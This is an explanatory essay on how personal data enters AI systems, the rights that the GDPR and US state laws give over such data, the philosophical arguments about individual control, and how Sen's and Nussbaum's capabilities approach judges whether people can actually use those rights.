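# Individual control over personal data in AI systems, and accountability proposals based on the capabilities approach

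## Personal data in AI systems and the rights people hold over them

Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name under a photograph, a medical letter or a chat about an unpaid bill. Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on enormous amounts of it, and the systems take in more each time somebody uses them. The European Union and a growing number of US states have responded largely by giving individuals control through legal rights to see data about themselves, correct it, delete it, move it or refuse its use. How much ordinary people can do with those rights has long been disputed.

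The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capabilities approach, a theory of justice that focuses on what people can actually do and be rather than what they own or what rights they formally hold. This matters for data rights because two people can have the same right to delete a record, but only one may have the time, knowledge, money or bargaining power to use it.

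### How personal data gets into an AI system

In 2016, Ilse, a hypothetical freelance bookkeeper in Rotterdam, put her résumé on a jobs site, and her running club posted a photograph of her with her name in the caption. She had never used an AI product, but both pages were open to crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. Crawling is the first way personal data gets into AI systems.

Common Crawl, a nonprofit, archives such copies, which people use to build training datasets. One such dataset, DataComp CommonPool, is a public collection of 12.8 billion images and their accompanying text, taken from snapshots of the web between 2014 and 2022. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) used software to flag likely personal information in a random sample of 12.8 million entries, then checked the flagged items by eye. From this sample, they estimate that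 the full set contains at least 136,000 images of résumés and that its face-blurring tool missed at least 100 million real faces. They also found credit card and passport numbers. The true totals are probably higher, since their text search worked mainly in English and the detection software misses a lot.

CommonPool is distributed as a table of image addresses and captions, with a script that downloads the images from those addresses. If the running club took its photograph down in 2024, anyone who runs the script today won't get the image, but the table still contains the caption with Ilse's name, and any model trained on an earlier download is unchanged. Outsiders can't tell which commercial models were trained on CommonPool, because developers rarely disclose their training data. However, its curators acknowledge a large overlap with LAION-5B, an older dataset, and the makers of the image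 generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Imagen have all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B.

By 2025 Ilse was using a chatbot. She asked it about a landlord who had kept her deposit, and later about numbness in her left hand. Conversations like these are the second way personal data enters AI systems, because the company may keep them and train later models on them. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 policies, notices and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concludes that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic had been the exception until it switched in the autumn of 2025. It keeps chats for thirty days if the user refuses training, and for five years otherwise. The companies mostly exclude business customers' data from training unless those customers choose otherwise.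 Most of the policies date from May 2025, and such documents change often, so these details may be out of date.

Chats can reveal more about people than forms do. A form might record that someone has an illness, while a chat tends to bring out how they got it and what they fear. Of the six companies, only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar identifiers from chats before training. Even without these identifiers, a chat may contain enough detail for a friend to recognise the person who wrote it.

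The assistant gained a third way to get Ilse's data when she connected it to her mailbox and calendar. Looking up a message does not change the model. Software copies the message into the material the model reads before answering, and the copy may then disappear, stay in a log, or become part of the assistant's memory of her. King and colleagues report that four of the six companies offer chatbots that carry details about a user from one session to the next. Google says it may train on uploaded files, while Microsoft says it does not. If the assistant is an agent, it can also take steps such as sending an email or booking an appointment. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) count seven states that information passes through in such systems, from collection through retrieval, inference and memory to action, and argue that older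 methods of data governance dealt only with collection.

Ilse's mailbox also contains other people's personal data, including her clients' invoices and her sister's letters about a divorce. Her sister has not connected any of her own accounts to an AI system.

Finally, a model can guess facts that a person has never disclosed. Ilse has never written that she might have multiple sclerosis, but a model given details of her numb hand, her tiredness and two appointments with a neurologist could well suggest it. Unlike repeating a sentence from training data, this doesn't require a record of the fact to exist anywhere. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) describes language models that infer location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation, and work out where someone took a photograph from what it shows; *Beyond PII* (2025) adds age, income and sex. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*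 (2026) points to evidence that such guesses accumulate over repeated chats, and *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) makes a similar point about several photographs of the same person, each harmless on its own.

An AI system can also make guesses about people who don't have an account with it. A recruiter could paste Ilse's old résumé into a system she has never heard of and ask how reliable she looks.

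### The legal vocabulary

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied since 2018. It defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. The résumé and the chats clearly qualify. The guess about multiple sclerosis also qualifies, even if it is wrong, because it relates to Ilse. The regulation uses a separate term, profiling, for automated processing that evaluates or predicts things like a person's health, reliability or economic situation.

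Ilse is the data subject, the person the data is about. Processing means doing almost anything with the data, from collecting and storing it to combining or erasing it. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

The controller is easy to identify for the chats, since the company behind the chatbot decides what to keep and what to train on. It is harder to identify for the photograph, which may have passed from the running club to a web archive, then to a dataset's curators and on to several developers. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, as the dataset only pointed to them. Ilse can also be a controller herself. The GDPR doesn't apply to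 purely personal activity, such as handling her sister's letters, but she handles her clients' invoices for work, so she is the controller for those and the assistant's provider is probably her processor.

Every controller needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as consent. AI developers often rely on another ground, called legitimate interests. It allows a controller to use data without consent if the use is necessary for the controller's own interests or someone else's, and the data subject's interests do not outweigh them.

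### The rights in the GDPR

Chapter III of the regulation, *Rights of the data subject*, gives Ilse the following:

- Information (Articles 13 and 14): the controller must tell her who it is, why it uses her data and, if she did not supply the data herself, where it came from.
- Access (Article 15): she can find out whether a controller uses data about her and get a copy.
- Correction (Article 16): the controller must put inaccurate data right and complete what is incomplete.
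- Erasure (Article 17): it must delete data on certain grounds, for instance that it no longer needs the data or used it unlawfully.
- Restriction (Article 18): it may store the data but do little else with it while certain disputes, such as one over accuracy, are open.
- Portability (Article 20): she can take data she provided to another controller, in a form that a machine can read.
- Objection (Article 21): a use based on legitimate interests must stop unless the controller shows compelling grounds that override hers.
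- Protection against solely automated decisions (Article 22): no machine may decide alone on something that seriously affects her, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or she explicitly agrees.

Requests are normally free. The controller must answer within one month, but can extend this by two months for complex cases. If it refuses a request, it must give reasons.

The rights don't apply equally well to all four entry points. Portability covers only data Ilse gave the controller, and only where its use rests on consent or a contract, so it may include her chats but not the club's photograph or a model's inferences about her. Article 22 helps her much more against the recruiter if the system rejects her automatically than if he reads its output and decides for himself.

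The right to information may fit AI systems worst, and the other rights depend on it, since people rarely send requests to companies they don't know hold their data. A controller that obtained data from a source other than the data subject must normally inform that person within a month. Article 14(5) lifts this duty where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, provided the controller protects their interests in other ways, such as publishing the information. A developer with billions of scraped images has an obvious argument for using this exception. Ilse's notice would then be on a website she has no reason to visit. A controller can also decline her request by showing that it cannot tell which data is hers. Lawyers and engineers still disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data at all.

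Parts of this law may change soon. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Member states rejected this in the negotiating position they agreed in October 2026, according to White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But they want the GDPR to state expressly that developing and running AI can rest on legitimate interests, which would settle a point that developers now have to establish case by case. None of these changes is law yet, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to set its own position only in February 2027.

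### What changes in the United States

The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU if they offer Ilse goods or services in the EU or monitor her behaviour there. An American chatbot company with Dutch customers therefore has to respond to her requests about her data.

If Ilse lived in the United States, her rights would depend on her state. Congress has passed no general privacy law, and Quinlan (2026) reported in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that experts saw little chance of one this year. In *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, written for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, Francis (2025) counted 19 states that enacted comprehensive laws between June 2018 and June 2024. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont joined them in 2026. The Forum now counts 23 such states, home to 48% of Americans, according to Data Governance Signal's *FPF report counts 23 US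 states with comprehensive privacy laws*. In the other 27, she would have to rely on narrower laws that cover particular kinds of data.

California's law was the first and is still the broadest. It gives residents six rights: to know what a business has collected about them, to delete it, to correct it, to opt out of its sale or sharing, to limit the use of sensitive data, and to receive equal treatment when they use the other five. It doesn't require a business to have a legal ground before collecting data, a major difference from the GDPR. It applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than about $25 million. Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, notes that most state laws aim to spare small businesses and many exempt nonprofits, though several do not.

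The exemption for public information probably matters most for AI training. The GDPR protects data about Ilse wherever a controller found it. California excludes information that a business reasonably believes she lawfully made public herself, or that widely distributed media made public, and Oregon's law is similar. Hong and colleagues think this could exclude large parts of a scraped dataset from both laws. If Ilse lived in California, she would have rights over her chats and over inferences that a business draws about her, since the law's definition of personal information includes inferences. Her 2016 résumé, on an open jobs site, might well fall outside the law. The exemption does not cover things she shared only with a chosen audience, or biometric data that a business collected without her knowledge.

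### Accountability

Data subjects have to act first to exercise their rights, but the GDPR also places a duty on the controller that applies whether or not anyone makes a request. This duty, called accountability, is set out in Article 5(2). It makes the controller responsible for following the regulation's principles, such as using no more data than it needs, and for being able to demonstrate that it does. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Accountability obligation* explains that organisations, not regulators, must produce this proof. Much of the work is documenting what data the organisation holds, for what purpose, and for how long.

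Political scientists use "accountability" in a more demanding sense. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, regulator or journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars had disagreed about whether the possibility of consequences belongs in the definition. Bovens holds that it does, because otherwise an organisation is only supplying information and can ignore the forum's judgement. He uses "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include bodies like ombudsmen, who often get results without any power to fine.

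Transparency alone is therefore not enough for accountability. A company that posts a privacy policy discloses information, but no particular reader has the job of questioning it. The policy becomes part of an accountability arrangement once a body such as the US Federal Trade Commission can hold the company to it. Bovens also separates accountability from consultation, because asking people beforehand what they want from a system may improve it, but there is no conduct yet to judge.

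If a chatbot company refuses a person's request for their data, the GDPR lets that person demand an explanation. To get a judgement or a sanction, they have to go to a court or a data protection authority. The authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ireland's authority takes the lead for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. In California, a state agency and the attorney general do most of the enforcement, and residents can sue under the state's privacy law only over certain data breaches.

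## Arguments for and against individual control

Data protection law is based on the assumption that people should have some control over data about themselves. The main arguments for this control predate modern AI and arose from worries about wiretaps, gossip and government files. Some also apply to AI training. Others give people a reason to object only when someone else learns something about them, which may never happen when a chat ends up in a training set.

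### Self-determination

Alan Westin's book *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) is the usual starting point. Westin, an American social scientist, defined privacy as the claim of people and organisations to decide when and how others receive information about them, and how much. Austin (2019), in *Re-reading Westin*, points out that this famous line is only the start of a longer definition, which describes a person moving back and forth between company and withdrawal. The argument runs roughly like this:

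1. People need to withdraw from others at times, to develop as individuals, stay emotionally healthy and keep up their relationships. At other times they need to disclose things.
2. The right balance differs between people and changes from one moment to the next.
3. Nobody else is well placed to strike that balance for them.
4. So each person should decide what others learn about them.

This argument is mostly about disclosure. When Ilse asked a chatbot about her numb hand, she chose to tell the company. If the company then trains a model on the chat, but no employee reads it and the model never repeats it, it is hard to say who has learned anything. Westin (2003), in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy*, later extended the claim to how others use the information. That would cover training, but the argument gives this extension little support, because Ilse can withdraw from other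 people just as completely whether or not her old chat helped to adjust a model.

A German case provides a better foundation. In 1983 West Germany planned a census with compulsory questions about religion, work, commuting and housing, and a fine for anyone who refused to answer. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) upheld most of the census but recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which the judges derived from the constitution's protection of personality and human dignity. They reasoned as follows:

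1. A free and democratic society depends on citizens who can act on their own decisions.
2. People who cannot tell who knows what about them will avoid behaviour that might count against them later, such as joining a public assembly.
3. Computers make this uncertainty much worse, because they can store data indefinitely, find it in seconds and combine it into profiles.
4. So individuals must, in principle, have the authority to decide on both the disclosure and the use of their personal data.

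The word "use" covers AI training. The judges also held that no personal data is insignificant any more, because its importance depends on what it can be combined with, so even the running club's photograph would count. But the second premise is a prediction about behaviour, so it applies to AI training only if people know or suspect that it happens and hold back because of it, for example by staying away from a demonstration.

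The right also has limits. In the court's view, personal data reflects social reality, so it never belongs exclusively to the person it describes. The state may override the right for a sufficiently important public interest if a clear law allows it, the intrusion is proportionate and there are safeguards. The case concerned a state that forced citizens to answer questions, so it does not settle what a private developer may do with a web page.

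### Dignity, power and a share of the value

In the same judgment, the judges also argued from dignity that the state may not compile someone's traits into a comprehensive profile, because doing so treats the person as a mere object of information. They thought the census did not violate this rule because its answers alone could not produce such profiles, though linking them to other agencies' records might.

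In AI, this argument is stronger against inference than against training. In training, Ilse's résumé is one example among billions, while a recruiter's system that collects what it can about her and rates her reliability comes much closer to what the judges feared. The argument is also an odd one for individual control, because if cataloguing a person is degrading, her consent may not make it acceptable, and a flat prohibition would fit the reasoning better than a right to refuse.

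The argument from power starts from what the holder of data could do. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long study mostly by researchers at Google, connect it with Carissa Véliz's *Privacy Is Power* and Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Both books criticise the unequal relationship between individuals and companies that offer free services in return for data. A simple version goes:

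1. Information about people helps whoever holds it to predict them, influence them and bargain against them.
2. The holder has this power even before using it, and the people concerned can rarely check it.
3. Nobody should have to live under unchecked power.
4. So people should be able to withhold their data or take it back.

This argument covers training as well as collection because it doesn't depend on anyone reading the data. Its last step is weak, however, because a model trained on millions of other people's chats may be able to guess Ilse's illness from three sentences, and deleting her own chats would barely reduce the company's power to do that. The premises may therefore support limits on companies better than they support individual rights. People also differ in how much they can withhold. Westin observed that the rich can withdraw when they like, whereas people who need public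 support have to reveal sensitive information or go without that support.

Finally, some people want a share of the value their data creates. Developers sell products that would be worth little without human writing, images and conversation. If people who contribute to a valuable product deserve part of the proceeds, then those whose data trained the model have a claim to payment, or at least to withhold their data until somebody offers terms. This argument is almost entirely about training, and it applies even if nobody learns anything about the people whose data was used.

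But people could be entitled to payment without having a right to refuse the use of their data. A government could, for example, tax AI developers and distribute the money without asking anyone's permission. It is also hard to work out what each person is owed. Removing one person's data from a set of billions of items barely changes the model, so by that measure each contribution is worth almost nothing, although together they are worth a great deal. In the case of the club photograph, the photographer, the club and the other runners could also all claim a share.

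### Is privacy control at all?

If these arguments are right, control is worth having. Many philosophers make the stronger claim that privacy is control over personal information. On that view, a company that takes away Ilse's control over her chats reduces her privacy even if nobody opens them. Others define privacy by access, so on their view she loses privacy only when somebody gets the information.

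The best-known objection to control accounts of privacy uses threatened-loss cases. In William Parent's version, a neighbour invents a device that can see through walls, points it at a house and then refuses to use it. Menges, in *Three Control Views on Privacy*, adds a couple arguing inside. The couple can no longer determine whether the neighbour sees them, so they seem to have lost control. Yet many people feel that the couple's privacy is intact until he switches the device on, which suggests that privacy and control are different. Similar situations have occurred in practice. American and British intelligence agencies collected enormous amounts of internet and phone data, as Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, and in most cases nobody looked at it.

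Menges replies that the objection defeats only some kinds of control, and distinguishes three.

The standard account of control, control as choice, defines it as being able to choose whether something happens. Menges thinks this account can answer the X-ray device objection. Building on the philosopher Julie Inness, he proposes that others diminish such control when they restrict a person's options in a way that damages autonomy, as a robber does by demanding your money or your life. An unused device does not restrict the couple's options, because they can still tell the neighbour about their argument or keep quiet.

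Negative control means being able to stop anyone who tries to get the information. Its defenders, Jakob Mainz and Rasmus Uhrenfeldt, say that the couple keep this control because the neighbour never tries. Menges disagrees, arguing that someone who has unknowingly swallowed a perfect truth drug has lost the ability to keep secrets, even if nobody asks a question.

Menges favours source control, the view that a person has privacy if, whenever data about them flows, they are the right kind of source of that flow. The idea comes from debates about free will, where some philosophers hold that people can be responsible for an act they could not have avoided, as long as it came from their own desires and beliefs. Nothing flows to the neighbour while the device is off, so on this view the couple's privacy is intact.

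Menges objects to defining privacy as choice over personal information, even if that definition also survives other objections. He imagines a housemate who secretly scrambles your emails, so your friends can't read that you have fallen in love. You have lost a choice about your personal information, but nobody has learned anything. The housemate has interfered with your freedom, and it seems wrong to call that a loss of privacy. Menges compares the case to the internet blackout in Belarus after the disputed 2020 election.

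Critics also cite the case of a man who freely tells complete strangers about his drinking. He was in control throughout, yet he seems to have given up some privacy. Menges answers that the man has kept his privacy for now but put his future privacy at risk, because the strangers can repeat the story. People's intuitions differ here, and further examples are unlikely to settle the matter. Access accounts also have an awkward case, which Austin takes from the philosopher Beate Rössler. A woman who has fallen into a crevice is completely inaccessible, but few would say that she is enjoying her privacy.

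Menges doesn't discuss what source control would mean for a training set, and his paper supports conflicting answers. He treats the agencies' bulk collection as similar to the unused device, which suggests that copies nobody reads leave privacy intact. But he says in a footnote that data can flow without anyone receiving it, as long as it moves away from its source. A crawler that copies Ilse's résumé seems to move data in this sense.

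A later paper, *The right to privacy and the deep self* (Menges, 2024), turns the idea into an account of the right to privacy. On this account, others have a duty not to make a person's information flow unless the flow expresses that person's "deep self", meaning their stable intrinsic desires, and does not conflict with it. Menges rejects the more familiar test of whether people want something and also want to want it, because small children rarely reflect on their desires. For example, a father who tells his three-year-old daughter's grandfather that she has chickenpox does not infringe her right to privacy, although she has never examined her wish for her grandfather's care.

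If training counts as a flow, this account seems to weigh against settings that allow it by default. When a company trains on Ilse's chats because she never noticed the opt-out setting, that use doesn't express anything she cares about. Strong enough reasons can still override the duty, and Menges leaves practical cases to future work. A company can't observe anyone's deep self, so it would probably have to ask users.

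### Contextual integrity

In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on social norms rather than on individual control. She developed the theory in the early 2000s, partly to explain why cameras in public places can invade privacy even though everyone there is already visible. Gabriel and colleagues illustrate it with an employee's medical history. It is an invasion of privacy if co-workers learn this history, but a team of doctors may see it without wrongdoing, even if they are all strangers to the employee.

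The theory describes every flow of information by five parameters. Suppose that Ilse writes to her neurologist through a clinic's website, and the clinic later passes the message to a company that is training a medical chatbot:

| Parameter | Original message | Reuse for training |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ilse | Ilse |
| Sender | Ilse | The clinic |
| Recipient | Her neurologist | The AI developer |
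| Type of information | Symptoms | Symptoms |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her treatment | Under a commercial contract, to build a product |

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis sets out a two-step test for flows like the one in the right-hand column. The first step is to compare the flow with the established norms of its setting or, for a new technology, of the most similar older setting. Medical confidentiality doesn't normally allow a clinic to supply messages to a software company, so the reuse is suspect. The second step is to ask whether the flow still serves general moral and political values, or the purposes of the setting itself. The reuse might pass if the model helps neurologists detect multiple sclerosis earlier. It would be much harder to defend if the developer wanted to use the messages to sell advertising.

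Ilse's permission may affect the outcome but doesn't decide it. Gabriel and colleagues consider this an advantage because the theory protects people who don't use a system as well as those who do, whereas relying on consent means following one party's wishes at a time. They also acknowledge that people disagree about the norms. Letting an assistant share contact details with the emergency services may seem harmless to one person but threatening to someone from a community with bad experiences of the police.

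The test becomes less certain if Ilse describes the same symptoms to a general chatbot. A chatbot resembles a doctor in some ways, but also a library, a search engine and a talkative friend, and each has different norms. This is the main criticism made by Diamantis, a law professor. Supporters of the theory have compared Google's search engine to a public library, where readers' records are confidential. But when Diamantis took his son to get a library card, he had to hand over his driving licence. If Google is a library, he argues, it could demand identification before every search. The second step is no more certain, because a judge must weigh freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and other values without a ranking. Diamantis expects companies to win most of these arguments because they can pay for better lawyers.

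He also worries about the long-term effects of judges' mistakes. A company can slightly change a practice that was wrongly forbidden and try again, but a wrongly permitted practice spreads, people get used to it, and it becomes the norm that the next judge applies. A company that changes its practices slowly enough may never break a norm.

This is a prediction about what courts would do with the theory. Diamantis allows that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available. He suggests repairing it by giving priority to the data subject's view of the setting, though he thinks such repairs would mean abandoning some of its defining features. Others would add minimum standards based on dignity. The worry about drift still seems well founded for AI, because chatbots are new enough that their makers have a large say in what counts as normal, and training on consumers' chats by default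 is already common.

### The case against a veto

The law could go further than it does now and let people veto, for any reason, the use of their personal data to train models. Serious arguments against such a veto start with the public value of broad data.

The German judges accepted a version of this argument, holding that a state needs good statistics if it is to shape economic and social development rather than leave it to fate, and that nobody can list all the uses of those statistics in advance. Something similar may be true of a model that helps with diagnosis or translation. Gabriel and colleagues note that, other things being equal, an AI system assists people better if it incorporates data from others like them. People who refuse to contribute data can still use the finished model, so each person has a reason to let others contribute instead. One refusal has almost no effect, but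 enough of them could make the model worse for everyone, including those who agreed.

Refusals also skew the data, because people who refuse usually differ from those who don't. Suppose a clinic wants to know how often a symptom is serious. If 30% of patients refuse, and the symptom is serious for 20% of them but only 10% of the rest, the true rate is 13%. A model trained on the remaining patients would estimate the rate at 10%. The error equals the share who refuse multiplied by the difference between the two groups, here 0.3 × 10 = 3 percentage points, and collecting more records from willing patients does not reduce it. The Federal Constitutional Court let the census remain compulsory for a similar reason. It found that lawmakers, given what was known at the time, could reasonably conclude that a voluntary sample would contain too many errors.

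Another argument against individual control is that it would limit the freedom to use public information. Historians, journalists and ordinary readers learn from what others have published without needing permission from everyone mentioned. Giving the people described a veto would help those with something to hide. The landlord who kept Ilse's deposit, for example, could demand that developers leave out every tenant's public complaint about him. On this view, a model that learns from an open web page does what readers have always done, and a law against it restricts the pursuit of knowledge. Menges quotes the philosopher Anita Allen's more general point that in many areas of policy it is "wrong to insist on individual control over personal data".

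Together, these arguments seem strong enough to justify rejecting an absolute veto. They are much weaker against the rights people actually have, which are already limited. Under the GDPR, compelling grounds can override the right to object, and the right to erasure has exceptions for freedom of expression and some research.

The census is also a poor precedent for taking data freely. The court allowed compulsory collection only under strict conditions, including confidentiality, early anonymisation and prompt deletion of names and addresses. It struck down the provisions that let local authorities correct their population registers with census answers and let officials pass identifiable data to other agencies. Besides their constitutional reason, the judges gave the practical one that people who don't trust the collector may give false answers. A developer that relied on the comparison would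 have to accept similar restrictions, such as never using training data to assess the individuals in it. It would also have to show that its model serves a public function, because the court allowed compulsory statistics only for that purpose.

Scraped data already has many gaps, because a crawler finds only people who post on open pages or whom others post about there. A developer that wants to include missing groups could pay them to contribute or give them better reasons to trust it. Where a gap would be dangerous, as in medicine, lawmakers could write a narrow exception to individual control.

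Technology may also reduce the conflict. Gabriel and colleagues describe methods that would let people pool their data to train a model without giving anyone a copy to reuse. Another method, differential privacy, adds random noise during training so that the model's outputs hardly depend on whether any one person's data was included. More noise gives better protection but makes it harder for the model to learn. Even if these methods protected data perfectly, they would only answer objections about disclosure. They would not satisfy someone who wants payment or objects to the use itself.

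The disagreement about public information is harder to resolve because it depends on whether publishing something permits every later use. Publication largely has that effect under California's law, but not under the GDPR. Supporters of contextual integrity would say that Ilse's running club posted its photograph for members and their friends, and that copying it into a dataset with billions of others is a different flow of information. Defenders of free use can answer that the club chose an open page. But a model differs from a human reader in that it can serve millions of people at once, sometimes reproduces its training data, and may help a stranger guess things that no page stated.

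Austin thinks both sides pay too much attention to the individual's decision. She compares consent to shopping in a neighbourhood where no grocery shop sells fresh fruit or vegetables. Residents choose freely among the goods on the shelves, and clearer nutritional labels would help them choose, but they still can't buy fresh produce. Similarly, a person may have full control over a privacy setting when none of the available services offers much privacy. This problem is separate from the objection, made by Solove and others, that people can't keep up with all the settings. Austin would keep individual choice and regulate the conditions in which people make it, much as governments set speed limits and safety standards for cars without telling anyone where to drive.

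## The capabilities approach and what it demands of a data right

Austin's shoppers choose freely and still go home without fresh vegetables. Sen (1979) made a broader version of this complaint forty years earlier in *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford. He asked what a just society should try to make equal, and argued that the leading answers all left something out.

Utilitarians answer in terms of happiness or satisfied desires. The philosopher John Rawls answered in terms of "primary goods", which are useful to anybody whatever their plans, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect. Sen tested these answers on a man with a physical disability who gets less happiness than others from each extra bit of income. A society that maximises total happiness would give him less money than other people, because they get more happiness from it. Rawls's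 principle would give him nothing extra for his disability, because he has the same goods as everyone else. A society that equalised happiness might help him, but not if he were already cheerful. Sen supposes that he is, so he would get no extra help even though he still can't get about.

Sen concluded that these views leave out whether a person can do certain basic things, like move around, eat properly and take part in the life of the community. He called these abilities basic capabilities. His criticism applies directly to data rights, because Rawls's list of goods includes rights. Sen objected that such a list includes good things but omits "what these good things do to human beings". A government makes the same mistake if it judges its privacy law by how many people hold a right to erasure.

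### From a right to a real opportunity

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as cycling to work, being well fed or having refused a use of their data. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. People with different opportunities can end up in the same state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of a person who is fasting and a person who is starving. They may be equally undernourished, but the one who is fasting could have eaten. Likewise, a company may train on the chats of two people, one who read the setting and left it on and one who has never heard of it.

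Conversion factors are the conditions that determine whether a person can turn a resource into a functioning. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, explains them with a bicycle. How far it takes someone depends on personal factors (their physical condition and whether they learned to ride), a social factor (whether local custom lets women cycle) and an environmental factor (the state of the roads). For a data right, the personal factors include reading skills and knowledge of the law. An employer's power over staff is a social factor, and a poor internet connection is an environmental one.

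Robeyns also insists that "capability" is a neutral word, since people can be capable of murder or of riding a unicycle. The landlord who kept Ilse's deposit would gain a capability if he could erase every tenant's complaint about him, but that doesn't settle whether the law should give it to him.

### Sen's formula and two people with the same right

Sen put the theory into symbols in 1985. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, set out his formula, which defines everything that a person could do or be:

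Qᵢ(Xᵢ) = { bᵢ : bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ)), fᵢ ∈ Fᵢ, xᵢ ∈ Xᵢ }

- i is the person.
- xᵢ is a bundle of things the person has, and Xᵢ is the set of all the bundles they could have.
- c converts a bundle into its characteristics, meaning what the things are good for. Rice offers nutrition and a bicycle offers transport, whoever owns them.
- fᵢ is one way for this person to use those characteristics, and Fᵢ is the set of all the ways open to them.
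- bᵢ is the resulting list of functionings.
- Qᵢ is the capability set. It contains every bᵢ that the person could reach by choosing a bundle from Xᵢ and a way of using it from Fᵢ.

Saith (2001), in *Capabilities*, gives the example of someone who owns a sack of rice and a bicycle. If he cycles, he burns energy and ends up mobile but only moderately nourished. If he stays at home, he is well nourished but stationary. These two combinations make up his capability set, and he chooses one. Someone with an intestinal parasite could own the same rice and bicycle and have a worse set, because the same food would nourish him less.

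Sen wrote the formula for commodities. Using it for a legal right is a modest extension, since Robeyns already applies conversion factors to things like educational degrees.

Suppose a staffing agency in Rotterdam trains a model on the messages people send through its app to predict who will accept a shift. The agency relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, so every worker has the right to object. Ilse takes an occasional bookkeeping job through the agency but earns most of her income from her own clients. Marius packs parcels at night. He moved from Romania last year, reads almost no Dutch, and learns every Friday whether he has work the following week. The objection form is in Dutch and asks for reasons connected with the person's own situation, and the supervisor who assigns the shifts reads the answers.

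Both have the same x, the right to object, and it has the same characteristic c(x), a means of stopping the training. The difference lies in F. Ilse can fill in the form or ignore it, and her other clients protect her income either way. Marius can only ignore it. If each pair shows what happens to the person's messages and then to their income, the sets are:

- Ilse: {[used, safe], [left out, safe]}
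- Marius: {[used, safe]}

Suppose a cousin translates the form and Marius gives up an hour's sleep to complete it. He gains an option, but a poor one, because the supervisor may take offence and offer him fewer shifts. Punishing him for using the right would probably be unlawful, but he would have to prove it after losing the pay. His set becomes {[used, safe], [left out, at risk]}.

Each of them now has two options, so counting options would rank them as equal. Saith describes a better test, proposed by Sen, which compares the options in pairs. For each of Marius's options, Ilse has one at least as good, and [left out, safe] is clearly better than [left out, at risk], so her set is better. The test doesn't always produce an answer. If one person could refuse training but never get a copy of their data, and another could get a copy but never refuse training, someone would have to decide which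 matters more.

Robeyns adds a term, z, for social and environmental conditions, so the formula becomes b = f(c(x), z). Marius's poor Dutch then belongs in f, and the supervisor's power over his shifts belongs in z. This distinction helps in looking for remedies, although f and z are less separate than the notation suggests. Marius's Dutch is an obstacle only because the agency wrote the form in Dutch. Robeyns makes the same point about a person who can't walk, whose mobility depends heavily on whether there are wheelchairs, decent roads and accessible buses. If the agency offered the form in Romanian, stopped asking for reasons and sent the answers to someone with no say over shifts, Marius's set would match Ilse's without any change in Marius himself.

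Suppose Ilse never gets round to objecting. The agency's records would then be the same for her and Marius, with no objection and their messages in use. We therefore can't infer from a low rate of objections whether people are content or trapped. Saith explains Sen's idea of a "refined functioning", which describes what a person did together with what they could have done instead. Described this way, the two cases differ, because Ilse left her messages in when she could have taken them out without losing anything, and Marius didn't have that option.

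### What Nussbaum adds

The formula doesn't tell a government which capabilities to protect or how much of each is enough. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, explains that Sen uses neither a threshold nor a specific list, because his main aim is to compare how well people's lives are going. She wants a theory of basic justice, with entitlements that every government owes its people. Crooked Timber's *Martha Nussbaum’s Creating Capabilities* (2011) names her ten central capabilities in order, and Saith gives fuller descriptions of them:

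1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: having good health, enough food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from assault, and having choices about sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind in a way that education has informed, with freedom of expression and religion.
5. Emotions: forming attachments to people and things.
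6. Practical reason: working out what a good life is and planning one's own.
7. Affiliation: living with and for others, with self-respect and protection against discrimination.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment, both political and material.

Nussbaum treats all ten capabilities as essential, so a government can't make up for a missing political voice with better hospitals. Saith reports that Nussbaum set two thresholds in her earlier work. A life below the lower one is so impoverished that it hardly counts as human. A life between the two is human but not good, and public policy should bring everybody above the higher one. *Capabilities for All?* (Begon, 2017) roughly matches the higher threshold to what citizens can demand from their own government and the lower one to what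 all human beings are owed. In later work, Nussbaum ties the theory closely to dignity, so that a person below the threshold lacks what a dignified life requires.

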